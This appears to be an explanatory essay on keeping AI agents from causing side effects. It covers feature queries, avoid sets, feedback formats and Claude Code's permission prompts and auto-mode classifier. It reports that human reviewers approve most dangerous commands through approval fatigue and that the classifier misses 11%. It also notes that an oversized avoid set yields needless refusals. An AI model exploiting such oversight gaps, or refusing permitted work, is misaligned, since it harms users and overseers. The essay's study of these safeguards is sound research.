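In the office without a safe path, the 2020 agent asks about one feature at a time and gets the answer before choosing the next question. Zhang and colleagues give the agent a probability p_F(φ) that each unknown feature φ is free, and they treat the features as independent. The agent tries to find a safe policy or prove that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average.

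The paper's worked example has two routes to a switch and four numbered features. For clarity, suppose both routes require the agent to open a gate, after which one route crosses carpet A and the other crosses carpet B. The fourth feature is irrelevant. The gate is free with probability 0.5 and each carpet with probability 0.6.

A simple strategy is to pick the route that is most likely to be safe and ask about its likeliest feature. The routes are equally likely, so the agent can choose either, and it begins with the carpet on that route, say A. If A is free, one more question about the gate settles the matter. If A is locked, it asks about B. It can give up if B is locked too, and otherwise has to ask about the gate. The expected number of questions is

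0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24.

It is better to start with the gate. Half the time the gate is locked, and the agent can stop after one question because both routes are closed. Otherwise it asks about A, and about B only if A is locked:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

The gate is less likely to be free than either carpet, but the answer about it affects both routes. To find such features systematically, Zhang and colleagues use irreducible infeasible sets, a concept from linear programming. In their version, the agent has no safe policy for reaching its goal if all the unknown features in such a set are locked, even if every other unknown feature is free. The set is irreducible because freeing any one of its features would make a safe policy possible. The example has two of these sets, {gate} and {A, B}. The set {gate, A} also blocks both routes, but it isn't irreducible,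 since freeing A would not help while the gate is locked.

The agent can now follow its progress towards both possible outcomes with two collections of sets:

- S_rel contains the features that each dominating policy changes, here {gate, A} and {gate, B}. No safe policy exists once every set in S_rel includes a locked feature.
- S_IIS contains the irreducible infeasible sets, here {gate} and {A, B}. A safe policy exists once every set in S_IIS includes a free feature.

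Each condition is a set-cover problem, where the aim is to find a few elements that together cover every set in a collection. In an ordinary set-cover problem the solver picks the elements directly, but here the agent picks a feature to ask about, and the answer determines which collection the feature helps to cover. If the gate is free, it covers the set {gate} in S_IIS. If it is locked, it covers both sets in S_rel and the agent can stop.

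### Two heuristics

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for both collections, the expected progress from asking about a particular feature never increases as other answers come in. This property is called adaptive submodularity. Golovin and Krause had shown that for problems of this kind it is nearly optimal to ask, at each point, the question with the largest expected progress. This result alone doesn't determine which question to ask, because the agent learns only from the answers which collection it will end up covering.

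The set-cover heuristic therefore adds up the progress towards the two outcomes. Let S_IIS[φ] and S_rel[φ] be the sets in each collection that contain the feature φ, and let p_L(φ) = 1 − p_F(φ) be the probability that φ is locked. The score of a question about φ is

h(φ) = p_F(φ) × |S_IIS[φ]| / |S_IIS| + p_L(φ) × |S_rel[φ]| / |S_rel|,

where the bars give the number of sets in a collection. For the gate this is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and for each carpet it is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The agent asks about the gate first, which is the best choice.

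The set-cover heuristic gives equal weight to both outcomes even when one is very unlikely. Suppose the gate is free with probability 0.9 and each carpet with probability 0.1. The user has probably locked both carpets, and asking about them is the quickest way to prove that there is no safe policy. The heuristic still scores the gate higher, at 0.55 against 0.5 for each carpet, so it asks about the gate first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the carpets would take 2.09.

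The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic corrects this by estimating how many questions remain. If P⊤ is the probability that a safe policy exists and P⊥ the probability that none does, the estimate is

ICR = P⊤ × |S_IIS| / max over φ of ( p_F(φ) × |S_IIS[φ]| ) + P⊥ × |S_rel| / max over φ of ( p_L(φ) × |S_rel[φ]| ).

Each term divides the number of sets still to cover by the most that one question can cover on average, and weights the result by how likely the agent is to need it. The agent then asks the question that it expects to leave the lowest estimate. With the changed probabilities, the estimate is about 3.3 after a question about the gate and 1.2 after a question about a carpet, so the agent asks about a carpet. The true averages are 1.71 and 1.09, so the estimate is rough but puts the questions in the right order. It also takes longer to compute, because the agent has to go through every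 way the user might have divided the remaining features to calculate P⊤ and P⊥.

### How many questions the agents asked

The 2020 experiments used a 6 × 6 grid again, with five random walls and 10 to 14 carpets. The agent could now move only north, south, east or west. Zhang and colleagues gave each carpet a random probability, between 0 and 1, of being free, and ran 200 trials for each data point.

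Zhang and colleagues compared the heuristics with an exact method that plans the whole sequence of questions in advance. It treats the questioning as an MDP in which each state records which relevant features are free, locked or still unknown. With n relevant features there are up to 3ⁿ states, or almost 4.8 million for 14 features. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to compute each question. Both heuristics took far less time and asked nearly as few questions. They also asked fewer questions than the simpler strategies tested. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic came closest to the optimum and was only slightly slower than the set-cover heuristic. The differences are modest, since the chart of average numbers of questions runs only from about 1.5 to 3.

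The heuristics may be more valuable for their consistency. In a second experiment with 14 carpets, Zhang and colleagues drew the probabilities from narrower ranges, such as 0 to 0.5 or 0.1 to 0.6. Their two heuristics stayed close to the optimum in all of these ranges. A version that used only S_IIS did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and one that used only S_rel did well when most were likely to be locked. Asking the question most likely to settle whether a safe policy existed had nearly matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment, but it did much worse for some of the narrower ranges.

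Zhang and colleagues also tried a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls, which is far too large for the exact method. The agent spent at most five seconds computing S_rel and S_IIS, then chose its question from whatever sets it had found. They compared it with an imaginary agent that already knows all the answers and asks only the minimum number of questions needed to confirm them. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic again came closest to this minimum, which no real agent can be expected to match.

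The 2020 agent stops asking as soon as it has any safe policy, even a slow one. Suppose the office has no long way round and each relevant feature is free with probability 0.5. The only irreducible infeasible set is {carpet, d2}, and three of the four dominating policies change d2. The set-cover heuristic scores d2 at 0.875 and the carpet at 0.625, so the agent asks about d2. If d2 is free, the agent stops and takes the route worth −9, even though the carpet may also be free and the route across it is worth −4. Asking about the carpet first would also take 1.5 questions on average and would more often lead to the better route. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent that can ask more questions could then use the 2018 method to improve its policy. They leave the problem of considering policy values from the start to future work.

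Both papers measure the burden on the user by counting features. But some questions take more effort to answer than others, and researchers who study how machines learn from people have begun to account for this. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which is not about side effects, proposes choosing the question that yields the most information relative to the burden on the user, such as mental effort or response time. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses questions about side effects based on information. Its robot decides which states to ask about and what format of feedback to request, so that it asks for detailed feedback only where this is most useful.

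However, a question can be informative without helping the agent plan. If the irrelevant fourth feature in the gate example were free with probability 0.5, asking about it would yield one bit of information about the user's wishes, the same as asking about the gate. But the answer could not help the agent find a safe route or rule one out. Zhang and colleagues avoid such questions by first working out which features are relevant.

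### What a badly chosen question costs

Many of these methods are approximate, but the agent uses them only to choose its questions. Once it has the answers, it solves the linear program again, treating every feature as locked unless it knows the feature is free, and follows the resulting policy. A poor question may leave the agent with fewer useful permissions than it could have had, but it doesn't give the agent any permission that the user withheld.

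Suppose the agent runs out of computing time before it discovers that the carpet is relevant. It asks about d2 instead, the user says yes, and it takes the route worth −9. If the carpet was free, the agent has wasted five steps, but the carpet stays clean. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that starts with a safe policy can always fall back on it. An agent without one may ask many useless questions, but if it keeps asking, it will find a safe policy, if one exists, by the time it has asked about every unknown feature.

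The same reasoning limits the damage from an apparent error in the 2020 paper. Zhang and colleagues compute the irreducible infeasible sets as those that share exactly one feature with each dominating policy, which is too narrow. Suppose three routes change the features {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Locking a and b blocks all three routes, and freeing either feature opens one, so {a, b} fits their definition of an irreducible infeasible set. But it shares two features with the first route, and no set of features shares exactly one with each of the three. An agent that relied on this shortcut would have an empty S_IIS, conclude at once that a safe policy existed, and stop asking. The linear program would then have no solution, because all three features would still be unknown. The agent would do no damage, but it would fail at a task that two questions might have made possible. In the 10 × 10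 experiment, the agent avoided this problem by using the linear program to decide when to stop.

In their 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that if all boxes are certain to have the same status, the agent can ask about one and skip the others. They include this shortcut among the simplifications that don't undermine safety. However, the agent then treats permission to move b1 as permission to move b2, and the linear program allows it. If only b2 contains something fragile, the agent may break it. The shortcut is therefore safe only if the boxes do have the same status, whereas a mistake in choosing the question would only have delayed the agent.

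## The argument from forbidden states to safety

However the agent chooses its questions, it ends up with a policy that never enters the avoid set. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues call such a policy safe if it also reaches the goal. The reasoning from "never enters" to "safe" fits in three lines. Let Z be the avoid set and H the set of harmful states:

- Every harmful state is in the avoid set: H ⊆ Z.
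- The agent enters Z with probability zero.
- Therefore, the agent enters H with probability zero.

The conclusion follows because any run that enters H also enters Z, so entering H can't be more likely than entering Z. If the agent has a 1% chance of entering Z, its chance of entering H is at most 1%. But if Z is missing even one harmful state, the first line is false and this limit no longer holds. The agent may enter the missing state on every run, and will if its best route leads through it. In the flat with the dirty kitchen floor, the best route goes through the hall, so the agent breaks the vase every time if the avoid set leaves it out.

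### Six premises

By "safe", Zhang and colleagues mean that the policy doesn't "negatively surprise the human". The stronger claim that nobody comes to harm depends on six premises:

1. The user's answers are right.
2. Every harm shows in some feature of the agent's model.
3. Whether a change is acceptable does not depend on other changes, or on order or timing.
4. The features have harmless values at the start, and only the agent changes them.
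5. The list of locked features covers everyone affected, not just the user.
6. The agent that actually runs stays out of the avoid set.

If a state is harmful, the harm shows in some feature (premise 2), say the vase. The vase was harmless at the start (premise 4), so it must have changed. That change is unacceptable whatever else has happened (premise 3), and the user's list takes account of whoever would object to it (premise 5), so the user has correctly locked the vase (premise 1). The agent treats a feature as free only if the user has left it free, so it treats the vase as locked or unknown. Every harmful state is therefore in Z, which is the first line of the argument. The second line is premise 6, which needs the second half of premise 4 because an agent can't stay out of states that come about by themselves.

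Each premise can fail. The user may allow the study door to be open and forget about the cat. A cleaning product may give off fumes that are not represented by any feature. The cat may be able to get out only when two doors are both open. A pan may catch fire while the agent stands by. A neighbour may object to something the user allows. The agent may also slip, or have a wrong model of what its actions do.

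Zhang and colleagues state or relax most of these premises themselves. For the first, they assumed in 2018 that the agent's knowledge is "consistent with that of the user", and in 2020 they added that the user understands the features. Both conditions compare the agent with the user, so neither helps if the user is mistaken. The second and sixth premises rest largely on one sentence of the 2018 paper: "The agent knows the complete MDP model". If that is true, the linear program keeps the agent out of Z. But a model can completely describe how its own features change and still have no feature for fumes.

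Zhang and colleagues relax the third premise in their discussion of extensions. A user might let the agent move boxes only a short distance, or leave interior doors open only while the exterior doors are shut. The agent then has to plan for combinations of values instead of a list of features, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as states. They suggest simplifying the problem conservatively, for instance by always restoring a feature that the user would sometimes let the agent leave changed.

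Both papers also assume that features are "independent", meaning that the agent can't infer from an answer about one box whether it may move another. This assumption affects which questions are worth asking. It differs from the third premise, which is about whether the answers together rule out harm. For example, the agent may be unable to infer the user's view on opening one door from their view on opening another, even if opening both is dangerous.

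On the fourth premise, Zhang and colleagues say that feature values are "static unless changed by the robot", and leave relaxing this assumption to future work. The assumption doesn't quite hold in their own examples. In 2018, they list the current time, which changes whatever the agent does, as a state feature, so a designer would have to declare it free. They don't discuss whether the starting values are harmless, but the definition of the avoid set assumes they are. The starting state can never be in Z, because nothing has changed yet.

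As for the fifth premise, the agent in both papers has a single user. Zhang and colleagues mention "one robot answering to multiple users" as future work, but neither paper mentions people who are affected by the agent and give it no instructions.

### Why the assumption is attractive

Anyone with the model and the policy can check whether the agent stays out of Z. They start from the initial state, follow every transition that is possible under the policy, and look for a forbidden state. The sizes of the probabilities don't matter, so the result is the same if the study door sticks 30% of the time instead of half the time. The person checking can be misled only if the model treats a possible event as impossible.

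A prohibition also spares the designer from deciding how many broken vases are as bad as a lost cat. Penalties sometimes avoid that judgement too, as *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves for deterministic systems in which some states count as failures. Under mild conditions, there is always a finite penalty large enough that the best controller avoids failure wherever it can, and any larger penalty also works. The designer can therefore choose any sufficiently large penalty, although it is often impossible to calculate how large it must be. A prohibition keeps its advantage when outcomes are random because, as with the carpet in the office, no fixed penalty deters the agent from every small risk.

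The third attraction is that the prohibition is separate from the goal, so a user can give the agent a new task and keep the same list of locked features, and a designer can add the prohibition to an existing planner. How well this works depends on how the designer adds it.

### Avoid conditions in classical planning

Classical planning is the branch of AI in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists its usual assumptions: the number of states is finite, the planner can observe everything, the result of each action is certain, and the state changes only when the agent acts. The last assumption is half of premise 4.

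*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) adds a formula φ that must be false at the start and after every action. For the flat, φ could be "the vase is broken, or the study door is open, or the cat is outdoors", which describes the same set of states as before. But φ can be any Boolean combination of features, so it could also be "the study door and the front door are both open". This lets avoid conditions handle harmful combinations, which a list of locked features can't. They can handle order and timing only if the state includes features that record them.

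The most direct way to enforce φ is to add "φ is false" to the goal and to the preconditions of every action, so that a standard planner respects φ without modification. Steinmetz and colleagues tried this on 573 solvable tasks, allowing 30 minutes for each and counting any permitted plan as a success. The planner solved 43 tasks, and two less direct translations raised this to 93 and 152. Changing the search itself to discard every state in which φ was true raised it to 271. The translations did worse mainly because the planner first rewrites all conditions into a standard form, which can make a complicated formula exponentially longer.

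### States from which entry is unavoidable

A planner that completes its plan before acting can discard forbidden states. If it reaches a dead end, it can try another route before anything has happened in the real world. An agent that checks only its next step has already acted by the time it reaches a dead end.

Suppose a heavy wheeled agent has to get to the kitchen. It can take a ramp, which costs 2 in total, or a level corridor, which costs 5. A vase stands at the foot of the ramp, and the agent can't stop once it is rolling. There are four states, and the only forbidden one is the kitchen with the vase broken.

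| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ramp | take the corridor | kitchen, vase whole |
| Top of the ramp | take the ramp | on the ramp |
| On the ramp | brake | kitchen, vase broken |
| On the ramp | do nothing | kitchen, vase broken |

The agent stays in whichever kitchen state it reaches. If it only checks that the next state is permitted, it may take the ramp, since being on the ramp breaks nothing. But both actions available on the ramp lead to the forbidden state. Even doing nothing, which is safe in most of the examples so far, breaks the vase.

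The remedy is to work backwards from the avoid set. Start with L₀ = Z and repeat

Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ ∪ { s : every action in s has some chance of leading into Lᵢ }

until the set stops growing. Here L₀ contains only the kitchen with the broken vase, and L₁ adds the state on the ramp. The top of the ramp stays out because of the corridor, so the calculation ends there. An agent that keeps out of the enlarged set can safely check one step at a time.

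The linear program of Zhang and colleagues gives the same result without a separate calculation. It rules out both actions on the ramp, and therefore the step onto it, just as it ruled out the step onto the carpet, so their agent takes the corridor. An agent that doesn't plan this far ahead could step onto the ramp.

Control engineers have long worked with this distinction. Massiani and colleagues write that "Safety is defined as avoiding the failure set", and then explain why staying outside that set at each step isn't enough. They use the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. In the example, this kernel contains the top of the ramp and the kitchen with the vase whole. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) similarly separates the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set.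 *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is still clear of an obstacle but going too fast to brake in time. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that, for a robot, the direction it faces and the movement of other objects matter as well as its speed.

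The point of no return can be hard to notice. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a gas turbine that earns more at higher power but develops a damaging hum. At each step, the controller can raise or lower the fuel f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h and the reward are then

h_new = max( 2 · f_new · h, f_new / 5 ) and r = 4f_new² − ( (h_new − f_new / 5) / 5 )²,

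and a reward below −1 counts as damage. Suppose the turbine starts with f = 0.5 and h = 0.1, and the controller raises the fuel at every step. After seven steps, f is 0.85, the reward is 2.86, and the controller can still bring the turbine back safely. The eighth step increases the reward to 3.14, but damage is now certain. The humming grows whenever f is above 0.5, and even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the reward falls to −1.99 on the fourth cut.

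Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that damage will never occur. When outcomes are random, a state can be supercritical even if damage is not certain. If the brakes on the ramp worked 99% of the time, the agent would probably save the vase, but the ramp would still be supercritical and still be in L₁.

Steinmetz and colleagues look for a different kind of state, which they call φ-unsolvable. From such a state, the agent can't reach its goal without making φ true, although it may be able to stop without doing damage. Suppose the ramp had a landing where the agent could park but not turn back. The agent could stay there forever without breaking the vase, so the landing would be safe, but it would also be φ-unsolvable. Recognising such states early keeps a planner from wasting time searching beyond them.

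They developed two ways to do this. One finds "traps", sets of states in which the agent can neither leave nor reach the goal without making φ true. The other merges similar states into blocks and checks whether every path from a block to the goal passes through a block where φ always holds. Of 290 tasks with no permitted plan, the planner proved 83 unsolvable by discarding forbidden states alone and 139 with the best of the trap methods. Of the 573 solvable tasks, it solved 271 by discarding forbidden states alone and only 279 with the best methods. In three of the test domains, including one about repairing fridges, the only φ-unsolvable states were those where φ was already true, so looking further ahead was wasted effort.

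The gain on unsolvable tasks may not carry over to other problems, because Steinmetz and colleagues created many of these tasks by forbidding combinations of roads until no permitted plan remained. In any case, the gain is only in speed, because every plan the simpler search finds also keeps φ false throughout.

A controller that acts in real time needs to recognise these states early to stay safe, but this can take a great deal of computation. In a finite model, the backward calculation always ends, but the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no feature. In continuous systems, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Kresse and colleagues note that for some systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that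 no algorithm can solve every case.

Engineers therefore use partial solutions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes a predictive safety filter, which allows an action only if a backup plan would take the system to a set of states where it can remain. The filter would stop the agent from taking the ramp, since no backup plan starts there. The method of Kresse and colleagues repairs a controller that has failed a safety check. It looks for a better action just before the failure, and if there is none, it goes back a step and tries again. It would find no better action on the ramp, so it would change the decision at the top.

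### An avoid set that is too small or too large

The argument requires only H ⊆ Z, so a designer who is unsure about a state can add it to Z without weakening the argument. But a larger Z makes the agent less useful. If the user of the flat cares only about the vase, 480 of the 840 forbidden states are harmful, and the other 360 just restrict the agent. An avoid set that is too small lets the agent do harm, while one that is too large leads to detours and refusals, which are also harmful if someone needed the agent to act.

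The user's answers can cause both errors: a mistaken yes makes the set too small, and a mistaken no leaves it too large.

Designers who can't compute a safe set exactly can often choose which error to risk. Kresse and colleagues overestimate the set of states that a controller might reach. If this larger set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe, but a controller that fails this test may also be safe. Derajić trains a neural network to estimate how much extra distance a robot needs because of its speed and direction. The network can only add to the forbidden region around an obstacle that the robot has detected. If it adds too little, the robot may enter a state from which it can't avoid a collision, but the method never classifies the obstacle itself as safe.

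The turbine experiment gives an idea of how much an agent can lose by being too cautious. In one version, Hans and colleagues had the agent learn its emergency policy from a short demonstration of 324 steps. The policy was suboptimal at avoiding low rewards, so the agent judged actions unsafe too early and explored fewer states. It never damaged the turbine, and the data it collected were still good enough to learn policies with average rewards of 1.132 and 1.166, depending on the learning method. The best possible average was 1.166.

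## Whether the user's answers settle what is safe

The first of the six premises is that the user's answers are right. Zhang and colleagues' agent treats every yes as correct, so it acts on mistaken permissions too.

### What a yes takes for granted

To answer well, the user has to know which feature the agent means. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the agent's model may not match the user's, and they say that finding representations people can interpret is largely an open problem. If the agent asks about "door 2" and means the front door, the user may think of the kitchen door and give an honest answer about the wrong door.

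The user also has to foresee any consequences of a change that the agent's model leaves out, because the agent can't warn the user about those. For example, someone who allows the study door to be open may not have thought about the cat. If the model gives the cat some chance of slipping out at every step while the door is open, the linear program still rules out opening the door, because the cat is an unknown feature and permission for the door doesn't extend to it. But if, in the model, the cat stays put unless the agent moves it, as Zhang and colleagues assume of every feature, the agent opens the door and the cat leaves.

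Some answers are careless or inconsistent. A user in a hurry may say yes just to end the questions, or allow the boxes to be moved on Monday and object on Friday. Even the agent's looks, which have nothing to do with safety, may affect the answers. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a possible trend towards more positive feedback for a "cuter" robot. In a simulated test with two-thirds positive feedback, TAMER, an algorithm that learns from people's praise and criticism, never scored above −18. This evidence is weak because it comes from very few trials.

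Answers may also be related, although Zhang and colleagues treat features as independent. A user who wants the study door shut because of the cat will want the front door shut too, but the agent may still ask about it. The agent also can't use one answer to check another. If the user allows an open front door but refuses an open window for fear of losing the cat, a human helper would suspect a mistake and ask again.

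Even if the user rarely answers incorrectly, many of the agent's permissions can be mistaken when few features are free. Suppose the user gets 10% of answers wrong, in either direction. If half of the features are free, 10% of the permissions are mistaken. If only one feature in ten is free, correct permissions make up 9% of all answers (0.1 × 0.9) and mistaken permissions make up another 9% (0.9 × 0.1), so half of the agent's permissions are wrong.

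### Approvals, corrections, demonstrations and rankings

An agent can also ask about actions instead of features. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* compares several formats for these questions. Its agent assumes that all its actions are safe until feedback suggests otherwise, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent starts from the opposite assumption. It uses the user's feedback to label actions as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, then trains a classifier to predict the labels of other actions. The labels become penalties of 0, 5 and 10, which the agent weighs against its task objective.

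| Format | What the user does | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | accepts or rejects an action | accepted actions as safe, rejected ones as severe |
| Correction | watches the agent and steps in with a better action | the correction as safe, every other action in that state as severe |
| Demonstration | shows a safe action | the agent's own choice as severe if it differs |
| Ranking | picks the safer of two actions | the chosen action as safe, the other as severe |

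Approvals and corrections also have annotated versions, in which the user says how bad a rejected action is. The 2024 experiments also included gaze feedback, in which the agent compares the results of its actions with where the user is looking.

The agent can draw a false conclusion even from a correct answer. If both actions in a ranking would break the vase, the user still has to pick one, and the agent records that action as safe. A correction causes the same error when every available action does some damage and the user chooses the least bad. Demonstrations tend to make the agent too cautious. If the user goes left around the table and the agent would have gone right, the agent records the right-hand route as severe, although both routes may be harmless.

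In the simulations, corrections prevented side effects with the fewest answers, but they require the user to watch the agent constantly. Approvals took many more answers. Combining formats usually helped, with demonstrations working better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a task with vases.

### Choosing where to ask and in what format

Because the best order is hard to know beforehand, the agent chooses as it goes. It first groups states with similar features into clusters, then asks about a few states from each. After each round, it measures how far the answers differed from its predictions and takes more states from the clusters where it did worst. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

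D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(l) log( p(l) / q(l) ), summed over the three labels l.

In the longer version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, published in February 2026, p(l) is the share of a state's actions that have label l according to the feedback, and q(l) is the share the agent had predicted. In one example, the agent predicts that all four actions are safe, so q = (1, 0, 0), and the user's feedback marks one as having severe side effects, so p = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is then infinite because q gives that label a share of zero, so a program has to replace such zeros with small positive numbers.

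A more serious problem is that the shares don't record which action has which label. Suppose the agent believes that going north breaks the vase, when in fact going east does. Both p and q are then (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero and the agent concludes that it has nothing left to learn about this state. Since the 2026 version also uses the divergence to decide when to stop asking, the agent could stop before it learns that going east breaks the vase.

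For the format, the agent picks the f that maximises

ψ(f) · V_f / C(f) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) ).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the user will answer in format f, V_f is the information the format has provided, and C(f) is the effort it requires from the user. In the second term, which favours formats the agent has rarely received, t is the number of the current round, n_f is the number of answers so far in format f, and ε is a small constant. If users give approvals 90% of the time, at an effort of 1 and an information gain of 0.2, the first term is 0.18. If they give corrections 60% of the time, at an effort of 3 and a gain of 1.2, it is 0.24. The 2024 version prints V_f in the denominator, which would favour the least informative formats. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.

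The method reduced side effects in simulation but sometimes made performance on the task considerably worse. In the vase task, where some side effects were unavoidable, the average cost of finishing was 36 for an agent that ignored side effects, 54 for one that knew all the true penalties, and 63 for the adaptive agent.

In the 2026 version, thirty people also taught a robot arm to carry a plush toy and a rigid box past fragile and sturdy obstacles. Each of them tried four ways of choosing questions:

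| Method | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 |
| Earlier method that models the user's rationality | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 |

Choosing the states well made a large difference. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than one standard error. For workload, the only significant difference was between random states and the earlier method.

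The study provides little evidence about whether users know what is safe. The researchers had decided which collisions counted as mild or severe, and their instructions included examples of safe and harmful movements. The method assumes that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available", but according to the 2026 version, biased feedback can misguide the agent.

An agent can at least avoid questions that the user is likely to get wrong. Landolfi, Losey, Sadigh and their co-authors choose questions by weighing the agent's uncertainty about the answer against the user's own. If the agent thinks two routes are equally likely to be the user's favourite, asking which one they prefer yields one bit of information when the user is sure of the answer, but none when the user can't tell the routes apart and picks at random. In their user study, this approach produced easier questions.

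### Asking for help without a list of features

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't use a list of features. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks the user, called the mentor in the paper. The mentor shows what they would do, so they don't need to know how the agent represents doors or cats.

A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps is the product μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its steps.

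In place of the list, they assume what they call local generalization. If π is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations x and x′,

| μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety when the agent is in x but copies what the mentor would do in x′. This change is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if the mentor has pushed a door open in an empty hall, doing the same in slightly dimmer light should be almost as safe.

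This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor never would cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

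Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and L is 1. The wrong action is never very dangerous, and its risk of causing a catastrophe averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked about 1,000 sections has to guess in the rest, so it errs about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

A positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm called Hedge and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks before taking an action if its situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

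These bounds are weak unless n is very small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when T is one million, they allow a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions for n = 1, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions for n = 10. A real agent might do much better, but describing a household takes far more than ten numbers.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent also has to earn rewards and can't return from some states. Without help or other assumptions, an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and have no way to tell which is which. With a mentor and local generalization, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero.

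All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor regularly leaves the study door open and loses the cat, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where nobody can act as an almost perfectly safe mentor. The agent's measure of similarity also has to be right. If a hall with a cat behind the door looks almost the same to the agent as a hall without one, the agent may apply what it learned in the hall without the cat to the hall with the cat.

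### Permission prompts

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer, already ask for permission often. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Unlike Zhang and colleagues' queries, these prompts are about actions. A user who sees a command to delete a folder has to work out which files the folder contains and whether anyone needs them. Zhang and colleagues' agent uses its model to work out what an action would change, and asks the user only whether that change is allowed.

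Users approve nearly all prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were unacceptable. Anthropic says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

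A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's results, reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

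Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, though people may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Still, a plan lets the user judge many steps at once, before getting tired.

Developers and users have tried several remedies. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools so they can't do dangerous things, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Some users switch off all prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check each action before it runs. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans on 14 August (Hightower, 2026). In Anthropic's test, the automatic classifier caught 937 of the 1,053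 dangerous commands (89%) and did not get worse during long sessions.

Anthropic, which sells the product, reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The comparison has to include how many safe commands are blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one. In auto mode, permission also comes from a classifier instead of the user. The classifier missed far fewer dangerous commands than the testers did, but it still missed 11%, so it can't provide the reliable permissions that Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires.

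Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual review when Claude Code comments on a colleague's work for him. He does without most of the questions and saves his attention for cases that affect other people.

### When a poor answer beats none

An imperfect answer may still be better than no answer, but this depends on what the agent does if nobody replies. Because Zhang and colleagues' agent leaves unknown features alone, a mistaken yes can make it less safe than silence would. Let p be the probability that the feature is free, c the chance that the user then says yes, and e the chance that the user says yes although it is locked. If a correct permission gains G and a mistaken one does harm H, asking is worthwhile when

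p · c · G > (1 − p) · e · H.

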